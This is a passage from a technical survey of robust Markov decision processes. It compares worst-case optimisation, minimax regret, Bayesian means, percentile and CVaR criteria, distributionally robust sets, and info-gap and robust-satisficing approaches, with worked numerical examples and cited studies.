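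Convex s-rectangular sets have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but it may need to randomise. In another example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions can each give a reward of 50 or 100. The probability x that the first action gives 50 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and it equals the probability that the second action gives 100. An agent that always takes the same action can be sure of an expected reward of only 55. An agent that tosses a coin to choose expects 75 for every x, provided x doesn't depend on the result of the toss. If x could take a different value for each action, the set would be (s, a)-rectangular and the guarantee would fall to 55.

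The mountain's set of models is linked, since q is the same on the ledge and the path. The link makes no difference here, because the highest q is the worst case for both.

### One kernel or a new one at every step

Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, called nature or the adversary. In the static version, nature picks one kernel at the start and keeps it, which suits a fixed error such as a robot's mass being entered wrongly. In the dynamic version, nature may pick again at every step, which suits changing disturbances such as gusts of wind.

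The two problems can have different solutions because an agent can learn about a fixed kernel. Grand-Clément's process has a starting state, a good state and a bad state. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The best policy that depends only on the current state chooses by coin toss every time, and its guaranteed return is γ/[2(1 − γ²)], or about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, remember where the action led, and choose correctly from then on, which raises the guaranteed return to about 4.29.

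This advantage disappears if p can change between visits. It also disappears if p is fixed but may take any value between 0 and 1, because the set then includes p = ½. At that value both actions are equally good and every policy has a return of 2.37, so learning no longer improves the guaranteed return.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, examine 36 combinations of the agent's memory, nature's memory and the shape of the set. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value in 31 of them. It fails in the other five because the agent has more memory than nature and can use it to learn. The equation always gives the right value for (s, a)-rectangular sets, so the static and dynamic versions have the same worst-case value, as Iyengar had shown for reward maximisation.

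This is convenient for computation, but the solution for an (s, a)-rectangular set is a fixed rule for each state, and the calculation does not reward an agent for finding out that the true kernel is better than the worst one.

### How hard rectangular problems are to solve

Robust value iteration can approximate the solution to any desired accuracy, but computer scientists have also studied how quickly an algorithm can find it exactly. In 2011, Yinyu Ye proved that a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows as a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. A similar result for robust MDPs with (s, a)-rectangular sets took much longer to prove.

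Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time when each probability may differ from its nominal value by up to a fixed amount. They also point out that an earlier claim of a polynomial-time result was an oversight, because it relied on converting the robust MDP into a game with one action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

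*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) gives a second proof, which covers total variation. It analyses policy iteration, which fixes a policy, finds its worst kernel, switches to the actions that do best against the resulting values, and repeats until nothing changes. The number of rounds is at most on the order of the number of states times the number of actions times ln(1 − γ)/ln γ, where the last factor is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99. Finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is also strongly polynomial if the set limits the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

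Euclidean distance is less convenient. The formula for the least favourable distribution within a Euclidean radius contains the length of a vector, and therefore a square root. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues prove that solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that question, which dates from 1976. The difficulty doesn't matter if an approximate answer is enough.

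### How far a nominal policy can fall short

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Kishan Panaganti and Dileep Kalathil prove that a nominal policy can have a worst-case gap of order 1/(1 − γ). This theorem is an argument for robust MDPs, and they offer it as an answer to why anyone needs robust policies.

Their proof uses two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right. The agent starts in state 0, where going left keeps it in place and gives no reward. Going right from state 0 gives a reward of −100γ/99, about −0.91 at γ = 0.9, and takes the agent to state 1, where going right gives a reward of 1. In the nominal model, the agent then stays in state 1, so the nominal policy always goes right and has a return of 8.09. In the other model, going right from state 1 sends the agent back to state 0, where it receives the negative reward again, and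 the nominal policy's return is −0.048. The worst-case-optimal policy never leaves state 0 and has a return of 0 in both models.

The shortfall equals γ/[99(1 − γ²)], which is 0.048 at γ = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. It does grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1. But in exchange for this protection, the worst-case-optimal policy gives up far more return in the nominal model, 8.09 at γ = 0.9 and 98 at γ = 0.99.

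The total variation distance between the two models is also 1, the maximum, because both are deterministic and the same action in state 1 leads to different next states. We can bring them closer by letting the agent return from state 1 to state 0 with probability δ in the second model. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the nominal policy is still worth 7.35 in the second model, and it remains optimal in both models until δ reaches about 0.99. The theorem shows that a nominal policy can do badly when the set includes a very different model, but it has no bearing on small errors.

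### Conservatism

Critics most often object that the worst-case model is too pessimistic. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so a calculation that always assumes the most harmful wind may protect against conditions that will not occur.

Rectangularity makes the pessimism worse because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. For example, a route might have 100 icy stretches, each with its own record of 5 slips in 100 crossings. A rectangular set of 95% intervals includes the model in which every stretch has a slip probability of 0.11, so that a walker would slip 11 times on average. But if the errors in the estimates are independent, they largely cancel out, and a 95% interval for the expected number of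 slips is only about 4.6 to 5.4.

One response to this pessimism is to calibrate the set. Wang, Si and colleagues describe a balance between an adversary too weak to cover the changes the agent will meet and one so strong that the agent prepares for unrealistic changes. A smaller radius reduces the pessimism, but in the example above no common radius removes its cause, which is that the optimisation guards equally against every combination of errors in the set.

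Non-rectangular sets address the cause directly by linking errors in different states. In r-rectangular sets, for instance, each transition distribution is a known mixture of a few shared distributions, and only the shared ones are uncertain. Researchers welcomed these sets because they still permit dynamic programming when rewards do not depend on the next state. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that every policy has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The shared distribution that is worst for one state is worst for all of them, so the links never force a compromise like the one in states A and B. They conclude that these sets do not really change how a policy is assessed.

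So the reply works in principle, but it makes the problem harder to solve. A set whose links rule out some combinations of errors can be much less pessimistic, but the robust Bellman equation then no longer holds in general, and the designer has to use approximations or a method for that particular set. The objection does not apply to a designer who needs a guarantee against every combination, because such a guarantee has to be this pessimistic.

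### The choice of the set

A worst-case guarantee is only as good as the set of models it covers, and the designer chooses that set's centre, radius, shape and measure of distance. In the machine example, both actions had a radius of 0.1. If the radius for gentle running is 0.05 instead, its worst-case survival probability is 0.85 and its worst-case value rises from 2.50 to 2.98. Fast running is still worth 2.70, so the recommendation changes from fast to gentle running, even though the owner's views about machines and rewards are the same.

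The natural reply is to estimate the set from data. Statistical margins shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so an owner with four times as many records of gentle running has reason to halve the set's radius. The designer still has to choose a confidence level and a shape, but others can inspect these choices, and they matter less as the data grows.

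The reply only works with suitable data. Simulator records, however many, cannot show how far the simulator is from the real machine, and past records may not show how the machine will wear. Researchers often set the radius by trial and error instead. Panaganti and Kalathil computed worst-case-optimal policies for radii from 0.1 to 1.6 in FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice, and tested them in altered versions of it. The policy for a radius of 1.2 won most often. This radius is presumably on the scale where total variation goes up to 2, since on the scale that goes up to 1 it would allow any transition at all. Choosing a radius this way may lead to a good policy, but the evidence for the policy is then its test results, and the worst-case return is no longer a guarantee derived from data.

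### Ties in the worst case

Worst-case optimisation also ranks policies only by their lowest return across the set of models. Several policies may share the highest worst-case return but perform very differently in every other model, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

Abate and colleagues illustrate this with two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in the second state and nothing in the first. Action 1 moves the agent from the first state to the second with probability ξ, and action 2 does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. The agent returns from the second state with probability 0.5. The worst case is ξ = 0, when an agent that starts in the first state never leaves it and every policy has value 0. Every policy is therefore worst-case optimal, even though action 2 is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always taking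 action 2 has value 4.5 and always taking action 1 has value of about 2.9.

To address this, Abate and colleagues also require a worst-case-optimal policy to be best-effort, meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They prove that a policy meeting both requirements exists for every s-rectangular set. In their example, this policy always takes action 2.

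Their algorithm finds such a policy by first computing all the worst-case-optimal policies, then keeping those with the highest return under the most favourable kernel. If several are left, it compares how quickly their values change as the kernel moves between the worst case and the best. The extra computation is usually modest. In one test, they used PRISM, a standard program for analysing MDPs, on a slippery grid where each move came in two versions. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance of slipping that could only be the same or lower. On a grid with 10,000 states, PRISM on its own chose the better version in 21% to 85% of states, depending largely on which version the input file listed first. With the extra step, it chose the better version in every state, and the running time rose by about a tenth.

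The mountain has such a tie when the radius is exactly 1/60. The ledge and the path then have the same worst-case value, 7.33, and the ledge is better at every lower q, so it is the best-effort choice. At a radius of 0.02, the path's worst case is 7.3 and the ledge's is 7.2, so the path is the only worst-case-optimal route of the three, although the ledge's value is 0.5 higher in the nominal model. The best-effort requirement cannot change this, because it only chooses among policies whose worst cases are exactly equal. Abate and colleagues suggest applying it to nearly worst-case-optimal policies as a next step.

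## Averages, percentiles and regret over possible models

At a radius of 0.02, a walker who follows the worst-case rule gives up 0.5 of value in the nominal model to gain 0.1 in the worst one. Researchers who consider this a bad trade-off have proposed criteria that also take account of the other models in the set. Some need only the set, while others also need a probability for each model.

The differences are easier to see with a wider range, so suppose the walker knows only that q lies between 0 and 0.3. For criteria that need probabilities, assume every q in this range is equally likely.

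| Route | Lowest value | Average value | Value reached with probability 0.9 | Average over the worst tenth of models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | −2 | 4 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 8 |
| Path | 5 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.15 | 2 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The path has the better average and the smaller maximum regret, while the road does better in the other three columns, which depend only on the bad end of the range.

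### Weighing the nominal return against the worst case

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise pure worst-case analysis for three reasons. It can select a policy that is mediocre under every model. Its answer depends heavily on the uncertainty set, which designers often choose ad hoc. It also treats the nominal model like any other member of the set, although that model may be close to the truth and therefore a useful guide to the policy's real performance.

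They therefore maximise a weighted sum of the two returns,

λR(π, P₀) + (1 − λ) · min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

where λ = 1 gives the nominal policy and λ = 0 the worst-case-optimal one. They do not recommend a value for λ. Their method finds the best policy for every λ at once, so that the decision maker can look at the whole curve of possible compromises before choosing.

On the mountain, with a nominal q of 0.05, the road is best for λ below 0.4, the path for λ from 0.4 to about 0.93, and the ledge above that. Moving from the road to the path raises the nominal value by 1.5 and lowers the worst-case value by 1. Moving from the path to the ledge raises the nominal value by only another 0.5 and lowers the worst-case value by a further 7. A walker who sees these figures may find the choice easy without settling on a λ.

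The method works when only the rewards are uncertain and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. Errors in rewards do not change how often a policy visits each state, so the nominal return and the worst-case return are both sums over the same visit frequencies. The compromise is then a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. An algorithm can solve it for λ = 0 and then step from one solution to the next as λ rises. The number of steps can grow exponentially in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the algorithm works well in practice.

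Xu and Mannor tested their method on a machine that wears out. At each stage the owner either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, and the running cost becomes higher and more uncertain with wear. The nominal policy costs 16.79 in total in the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case. For the worst-case-optimal policy, the figures are 18.76 and 25.68. The owner can therefore cut the worst-case cost by about 12% by accepting a nominal cost about 12% higher, or choose a policy in between. They then drew 300 sets of running costs at random for each policy. Policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on a measure that gives large costs extra weight. The nominal costs in this test were the true averages, so a cautious owner benefited from less variable costs rather than from correcting a wrong model.

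Uncertain transitions are much harder, as Xu and Mannor show with a small example. A process moves to a north branch or a south branch with probability ½ each. The south branch always leads to a junction. The north branch leads to an exit with a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but to the junction in the worst model. At the junction, a safe action gives a reward of 5, and a risky action gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst. Setting λ to ½ gives the two models equal weight.

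An agent that comes to the junction from the south should take the risky action, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that comes from the north should take the safe one. In the nominal model the agent never reaches the junction from the north, so only the worst model matters in that case, and 5 is more than 4. The best action at the junction depends on how the agent got there, so a computer can no longer solve the problem one state at a time. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem is intractable in general.

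Their second criticism also applies to their own remedy, because part of the objective is still a worst case over a set that somebody has to choose. A larger λ reduces the effect of that choice but does not remove it.

### Minimax regret

The minimax-regret criterion chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest:

min over π of the maximum over P in 𝒫 of [R*(P) − R(π, P)].

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) cites Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) for this criterion. Like worst-case optimisation, the criterion needs no probabilities for the possible models. Its supporters prefer it because a model in which every policy does badly can dominate a worst-case calculation but adds nothing to regret, as with the storm that lowered the value of every route.

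Randomising can lower the largest regret. A walker who always takes the path has a regret of 2 at q = 0. If the walker takes the ledge with probability 1/9 and the path otherwise, the expected regret is 16/9 (about 1.78) at both ends of the range and lower in between. Ahmed and colleagues note that the optimal policy is randomised in general.

To compute regret, Ahmed and colleagues draw a finite sample of models, solve each one, and search for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the sample. This search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it quickly becomes slow to solve as it grows. To keep the sample small, they select models whose optimal policies disagree as much as possible. On a grid of 16 squares with five time steps, 15 models selected this way gave a regret within 10% of the regret over a test set of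 250.

Ahmed and colleagues also propose a substitute that is easier to compute, which compares each reward with the highest immediate reward available in the same state. It permits dynamic programming when the errors are independent, but it doesn't account for the states an action leads to. They found no correlation between the regrets of policies from the two methods.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found that policies chosen by the substitute often have high regret. They instead propose a Bellman equation for regret itself. The gap at each step is the loss from taking the current action and behaving optimally afterwards, compared with behaving optimally throughout. A policy's regret is the expected sum of these gaps. An imaginary adversary then picks the most harmful model at each step.

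This adversary is too powerful for non-rectangular sets, so Rigter and colleagues let it switch models only every n steps. This makes the figure more accurate but takes more computation. One of their tests involved an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea, with twelve hourly forecasts of the currents as the possible models. A larger n lowered the maximum regret. The exact mixed-integer program also did well on small problems, but on a medical problem it found no solution within ten minutes.

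Rigter and colleagues claim that their method is exact and efficient for (s, a)-rectangular sets. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even for these sets, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Checking that a given policy's regret stays below a limit is also intractable in general.

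The step-by-step method can overstate regret. Suppose there are two roads, each of which may be open (reward 1) or closed (reward 0), independently of the other. A traveller who tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of at most ½, which occurs when exactly one road is open. The step-by-step adversary, however, picks the model after the traveller chooses, so it can close the chosen road and open the other. This gives a regret of 1 for every policy. The method fails even though the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the regret for one action depends on the best return available, and therefore on the transition probabilities of the other actions.

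The largest regret can also lie in the middle of a range, where it is easy to miss. In an example by Engelen and colleagues, an attempt fails with an unknown probability x between 0 and 1. One policy tries again after a failure and the other gives up. With the example's rewards and a discount factor of ½, giving up yields x(1 − x)/(4 − x) less than trying again. The difference is zero at x = 0, when no attempt fails, and at x = 1, when trying again never helps. It reaches its maximum of about 0.072 at x ≈ 0.54.

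Minimax regret has two other weaknesses. It guarantees no particular return, so a walker who needs at least 6 should not take the path, which can be worth 5. Its ranking of two policies can also change when a third becomes available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose the walker could also use a sledge, which goes faster on ice and is worth 4 + 20q. The largest regret is then 12 for the ledge, 5 for the path, 4 for the road and 6 for the sledge. To minimise the largest regret, the walker should now switch from the path to the road, even though they won't use the sledge. Worst-case optimisation never changes its ranking of two policies in this way, since a policy's lowest return does not depend on the alternatives.

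Engelen and colleagues propose keeping several policies instead of one. They define the regret of such a portfolio as if the agent always used the best policy in it for the true model. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level between 0 and 1, and the largest regret is 1/4 with the single best calibration, 1/16 with a portfolio of three and 1/64 with five. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to finite sets of MDPs. On the mountain, a portfolio of the ledge and the path has a regret of 1. But the walker crosses only once and cannot find out which of them to use, so the figure is useful only to someone who can learn the model along the way.

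### The mean over a distribution of models

A designer who can assign probabilities to the models can simply maximise the expected return over them. With finitely many models P₁, …, Pₖ and weights λ₁, …, λₖ that add up to 1, the objective is

λ₁R(π, P₁) + … + λₖR(π, Pₖ).

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues call this a multi-model MDP in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models of the Parameters*. The criterion weights each model by its probability, so an unlikely bad model has some influence on the policy but does not determine it. The weights may come from expert judgement or data, and the calculation treats them as known.

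Each model is easy to solve on its own, but finding the best single policy for several models is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the state and time. A state may have a different value in each model, so there is no single value function to maximise. A policy that learns from its history can do better, but Steimle and colleagues leave such policies aside because they are harder to put into practice.

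Averaging the transition probabilities first and then solving the resulting single MDP takes less computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) does this for its "soft-robust" agents. During training, the agent gives equal weight to three hand-picked variants of a simulated robot, such as three lengths of pole to balance, and averages its estimates of future return over them.

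The return in the average model generally differs from the average return across models, and the difference can change the decision. In the machine example, with the same rewards and discount factor as before, suppose that gentle running gives a survival probability of 0.9 per step, and fast running gives either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average model is then the earlier nominal model, in which gentle running is slightly better (3.68 against 3.57). But the value of fast running is 2.70 in one model and 5.26 in the other, so its average return is 3.98, which is higher than that of gentle running. The average model would be correct if the survival probability were redrawn at every step. Here it understates the value of fast running because the survival probability, though unknown, stays the same from step to step.

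The difference shrinks quickly as the models become more alike. With survival probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81, the mean return is 3.575 and the return in the average model is 3.571, so both methods favour gentle running. Reducing the spread tenfold has reduced the difference about a hundredfold. Steimle and colleagues found in numerical tests that considering the models separately helped more when their parameters varied more, and that the average model could give a nearly optimal policy when the models were similar.

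A Bayesian designer also updates the probabilities with evidence. If the walker starts by treating every q from 0 to 0.3 as equally likely and then hears of 20 crossings without a slip, Bayes' rule lowers the expected q from 0.15 to about 0.045. The ledge is then best, with an expected value of about 8.2. The agent can also keep updating as it acts. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent's current beliefs about the model are part of the state, so it can plan to gather information when doing so would raise its expected return. Engelen and colleagues describe such planning as intractable outside narrow special cases. Rigter and colleagues add that a policy fixed in advance may suit medical decisions better, since regulators have to examine it before it is used.

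### Percentiles and the worst tail

A good mean can include some very bad models. A designer may prefer to name a return that the policy will reach with high probability. The percentile criterion does this by solving

maximise y over π and y, subject to Pr[R(π, P) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is over which model is true, and R(π, P) is already an average over chance events within that model. Setting ε = 0.1 gives the table's fourth column. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) presents the criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. On the mountain, the ledge is best when the required probability is below about 22%, the path between 22% and 67%, and the road above that.

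The percentile criterion suits a designer who has a fixed batch of records and must promise other people a certain return. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) argues that such a promise makes the policy less likely to disappoint them, and lets them collect more data or choose another strategy if the promised return is too low.

The difficulty of the computation depends on what is uncertain. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010), a later article by Delage and Mannor, finds that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. If only the rewards are uncertain and they follow a joint normal distribution, a fixed policy's return is also normally distributed, because it is a weighted sum of the rewards. With probability 0.9, the return is then at least its mean minus 1.28 standard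 deviations. No such formula exists in general for uncertain transition probabilities, and the general problem is NP-hard.

One can approximate the percentile criterion with a robust MDP over a set that contains the true model with probability 0.9. The resulting guarantee is valid but often too low, because the robust MDP uses the same set for all policies, while the percentile criterion excludes the worst tenth of the models for each policy separately.

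Percentiles take no account of how bad the excluded models are. Imagine a snow bridge worth 7 when q is below 0.28 and −100 otherwise. It is worth 7 with probability above 0.9, so by the percentile criterion it beats the road. **Conditional value at risk** corrects this by averaging the returns in the worst fraction α of the models. In symbols, it is

max over y of { y − E[max(y − R(π, P), 0)]/α },

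where the expectation is over models. For the snow bridge at α = 0.1 it is about −64, because two thirds of the worst tenth of models have q above 0.28. At α = 1 the criterion is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Since the mean is one of its settings, it is no easier to optimise in general. It also depends most on the probabilities of rare models, about which a designer usually has the least data.

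### Nested sets with confidence levels

Designers often know something about these probabilities without knowing the whole distribution. A statistical procedure may give them a 90% confidence region and a 99% region around it. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a sequence of such sets, each inside the next and each with its own confidence level. Many distributions over models agree with these levels. Xu and Mannor choose the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable of them:

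max over π of the minimum over μ in 𝓜 of E[R(π, P)],

where P is drawn from μ, and 𝓜 contains the distributions that satisfy the confidence levels.

Suppose the walker is 90% confident that q is at most 0.1, and certain that it is at most 0.3. The least favourable distribution puts probability 0.9 on q = 0.1 and 0.1 on q = 0.3. The expected values are 5.2 for the ledge, 6.8 for the path and 6 for the road, so the walker takes the path. The average q under this distribution is 0.12, and worst-case optimisation over the single range from 0 to 0.12 gives the same three values. Xu and Mannor prove that, under mild technical conditions, the general problem also reduces to a robust MDP with a single set, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. This is a considerable advantage over the mean and the percentile criterion.

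The approach needs information in the form of nested sets. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that nested sets describe a distribution with one peak well, but not one with several. If the mountain club either grits the path, so that q is near 0.02, or forgets to, so that q is near 0.25, any interval that covers both cases also covers the values between them, even though the walker has no reason to expect those values. Nested sets also leave out information such as a known mean or variance. The 2015 paper extends the method to more general families of distributions.

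Other families start from an estimated distribution. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) describes a version by Yang (2017) that includes every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the estimate. If the designer knows nothing about the probabilities, the least favourable distribution puts all the probability on the worst model, and the criterion becomes ordinary worst-case optimisation.

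### The dispute over priors

Supporters of using a prior, a distribution over models chosen before seeing further evidence, object that worst-case analysis discards information. Suppose the walker believes there is only a 1% chance that q is above 0.1, and considers all values equally likely within each part of the range. The expected q is then 0.0515, which gives the ledge an expected value of 7.94, but worst-case optimisation still leads to the road, worth 6. The walker would give up almost 2 in expected value to guard against something they consider very unlikely.

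Critics reply that the prior may be wrong. If q is really 0.3, the walker who trusted the prior is on a ledge worth −2. In their paper on the trade-off, Xu and Mannor say the main advantage of their approach is that the decision maker need not make probabilistic assumptions. The method of Rigter and colleagues likewise needs only a sample that covers the possible models, with no judgement of how likely each one is.

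How much an error in the prior matters depends on the policy. If two priors differ by a total variation distance η, a policy's expected returns under them differ by at most η times the spread between its highest and lowest returns over the set of models. For q from 0 to 0.3, the spread is 12 for the ledge, 3 for the path and 0 for the road. An error of 0.1 in the prior can therefore change the ledge's expected value by up to 1.2 and the path's by up to 0.3. A designer who distrusts the prior has good reason to prefer policies whose returns vary little between models.

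The worst case and the largest regret can be calculated without a prior, but they depend on the limits of the set, which a designer may know no better than the probabilities. Raising the walker's upper limit for q from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the worst-case-optimal choice from the path to the road. With a uniform prior, the same change raises the expected q only from 0.095 to 0.105, and the path remains the best choice.

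The walker can also check whether the disagreement about priors affects the decision. Returns on the mountain are linear in q, so the mean return depends only on the expected q, and the walker chooses the path under any prior whose expected q is between 1/15 and 0.2. In a process with many steps, returns are not linear in the transition probabilities, and the whole shape of the prior matters. The designer has to repeat the optimisation for each prior that seems reasonable, and each optimisation may be NP-hard.

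## Keeping a target as the model error grows

A designer may know what return is acceptable without having a prior or defensible limits for the set of models. For example, a hospital has a target range for a patient's blood sugar, and a delivery firm has promised its customers a date. With target-based criteria, the designer fixes the acceptable return and calculates how much model error is compatible with it.

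### The largest tolerable error

Let τ be the target. The stability radius of a policy π is the largest model error at which the policy still meets it:

ρ(π) = max { δ : R(π, P) ≥ τ for every P with d(P, P₀) ≤ δ }.

The designer chooses the policy with the largest radius ρ. A policy that misses the target even in the nominal model has no such radius, so the designer excludes it.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim based info-gap decision theory on this quantity, which he calls robustness, and presented the theory in *Information-Gap Decision Theory* (2001). Engineers have since used the theory to design structures for earthquake loads, and conservation biologists have used it to choose between ways of managing a species.

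Suppose the walker needs an expected reward of at least 7. The ledge is worth 8 in the nominal model and loses 0.4 for every 0.01 added to q, so it meets the target up to an error of 0.025. The path is worth 7.5 and loses only 0.1 for every 0.01, so it meets the target up to an error of 0.05. The road is worth 6, which is below the target even with no error. The walker takes the path because it meets the target over the largest range of errors.

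With a target of 7.75, only the ledge meets the target in the nominal model, and it tolerates an error of just 0.006. With a target of 5.9, the road meets the target however icy the mountain is, while the path tolerates an error of 0.16 and the ledge about 0.05. A higher target therefore reduces the error that a route can tolerate, and it can change the choice of route.

The stability radius doesn't measure how bad the outcome is when the error exceeds it. The snow bridge from the discussion of percentiles was worth 7 when q was below 0.28 and −100 otherwise. The bridge meets a target of 7 for any error below 0.23, a much larger margin than the path's, so a walker choosing by stability radius should prefer it despite the possible −100.

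### Fragility

Robust satisficing avoids this by also limiting the shortfall at larger errors. Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed the robust version for general optimisation problems with an uncertain probability distribution. In the terms used here, it solves

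minimise k over π and k ≥ 0, subject to R(π, P) ≥ τ − k · d(P, P₀) for every P.

The return R(π, P) of a policy π in a model P may fall below the target τ by at most k times d(P, P₀), the distance from the nominal model P₀. The policy's fragility is the smallest k ≥ 0 that satisfies this constraint for every model. At distance zero the constraint becomes R(π, P₀) ≥ τ, so a policy that misses the target in the nominal model has infinite fragility. For a policy that meets it, fragility is the largest value of (τ − R(π, P))/d(P, P₀) over all models other than P₀, or 0 if that value is negative.

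With a target of 7, increasing q by d leaves the ledge 40d − 1 short, or 40 − 1/d per unit of d. This ratio is largest at d = 0.95, where q is 1 and every crossing ends in a slip, so the ledge's fragility is about 38.9. The same calculation gives 9.5 for the path. The snow bridge falls 107 short at d = 0.23, so its fragility is about 465. The path is the least fragile of the three, so the walker keeps to it.

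| Target | Tolerated error: ledge | Path | Road | Fragility: ledge | Path | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.053 | 0.16 | any | 37.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.05 | none | 38.9 | 9.5 | infinite |
| 7.4 | 0.015 | 0.01 | none | 39.4 | 9.9 | infinite |
| 7.75 | 0.006 | none | none | 39.7 | infinite | infinite |

At a target of 7.4, the two criteria rank the ledge and the path differently. The ledge tolerates a slightly larger error, but the path has a much lower fragility because it loses value more slowly once the target can no longer be met. Both fragilities hardly change with the target as long as they are finite. On this mountain, they depend mostly on the model with q = 1, which no walker expects.

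Fragility also ignores any amount by which a policy exceeds the target. A walker who takes the path with probability 2/3 and the road otherwise expects exactly 7 in the nominal model and loses 6.7 per unit of error, so this mixture is less fragile than the path. But it misses the target as soon as q exceeds 0.05, and the path is better for every q below 0.2.

### Robust satisficing in MDPs

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, apply the idea to uncertain transition kernels. They start from a linear program that solves ordinary MDPs. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is then the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a), and the plan has to satisfy one constraint for each state s:

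Σₐ x(s, a) ≤ μ(s) + γ Σ P₀(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. In words, the plan cannot count on more visits to a state than the starting distribution and the transitions into the state supply. The policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the planned visits.

If the true kernel differs from P₀, it may supply fewer visits than the plan needs. Ruan and colleagues let the shortage in state s grow to at most k(s) times the distance between the kernels, for every possible kernel. They then minimise the sum of the k(s), or a weighted sum, while requiring the planned return to be at least τ. So k(s) limits missing visits and not missing reward, which makes it a different quantity from the fragility defined above. The two are related, though. Rewards in their model are never negative,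 and a missing visit costs at most r_max/(1 − γ), the most that an agent can earn from any state onwards. The policy's return under a kernel P is therefore at least

τ − [r_max/(1 − γ)] · Σ k(s) · ‖P − P₀‖,

where ‖P − P₀‖ is the distance they use. Minimising the sum of the k(s) thus minimises an upper bound on the fragility.

The problem has infinitely many constraints, because each state has one for every kernel. For a given state and plan, only the kernel that comes closest to breaking the constraint matters, and finding it is a convex problem. Ruan and colleagues replace that convex problem with its dual, which turns the full problem into a finite conic program that standard software can solve. This is slow for all but small problems. With 17 states and 17 actions, the commercial solver Gurobi took about 552 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for a robust MDP of the same size. Their own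 algorithm, which alternates between improving the plan and improving the multipliers that penalise broken constraints, also took about 9 seconds. A version that updates the multipliers for only a random selection of states each round took less than 3 seconds.

The target can be anything from 0 to the optimal nominal return. At the upper end the method gives a nominal policy, and above it no plan is feasible. Ruan and colleagues ran tests on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent swims against a current. They computed policies from the true kernel, ran them in 1,000 altered versions, and compared each method's predicted return with its policy's actual return.

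| Method | Predicted return | Median difference between earned and predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | 58.6 | −4.4 |
| Satisficing, target 90% of the nominal optimum | 52.7 | +0.9 |
| Satisficing, target 80% | 46.9 | +6.1 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | +15.6 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.6 | 27.2 | +27.0 |

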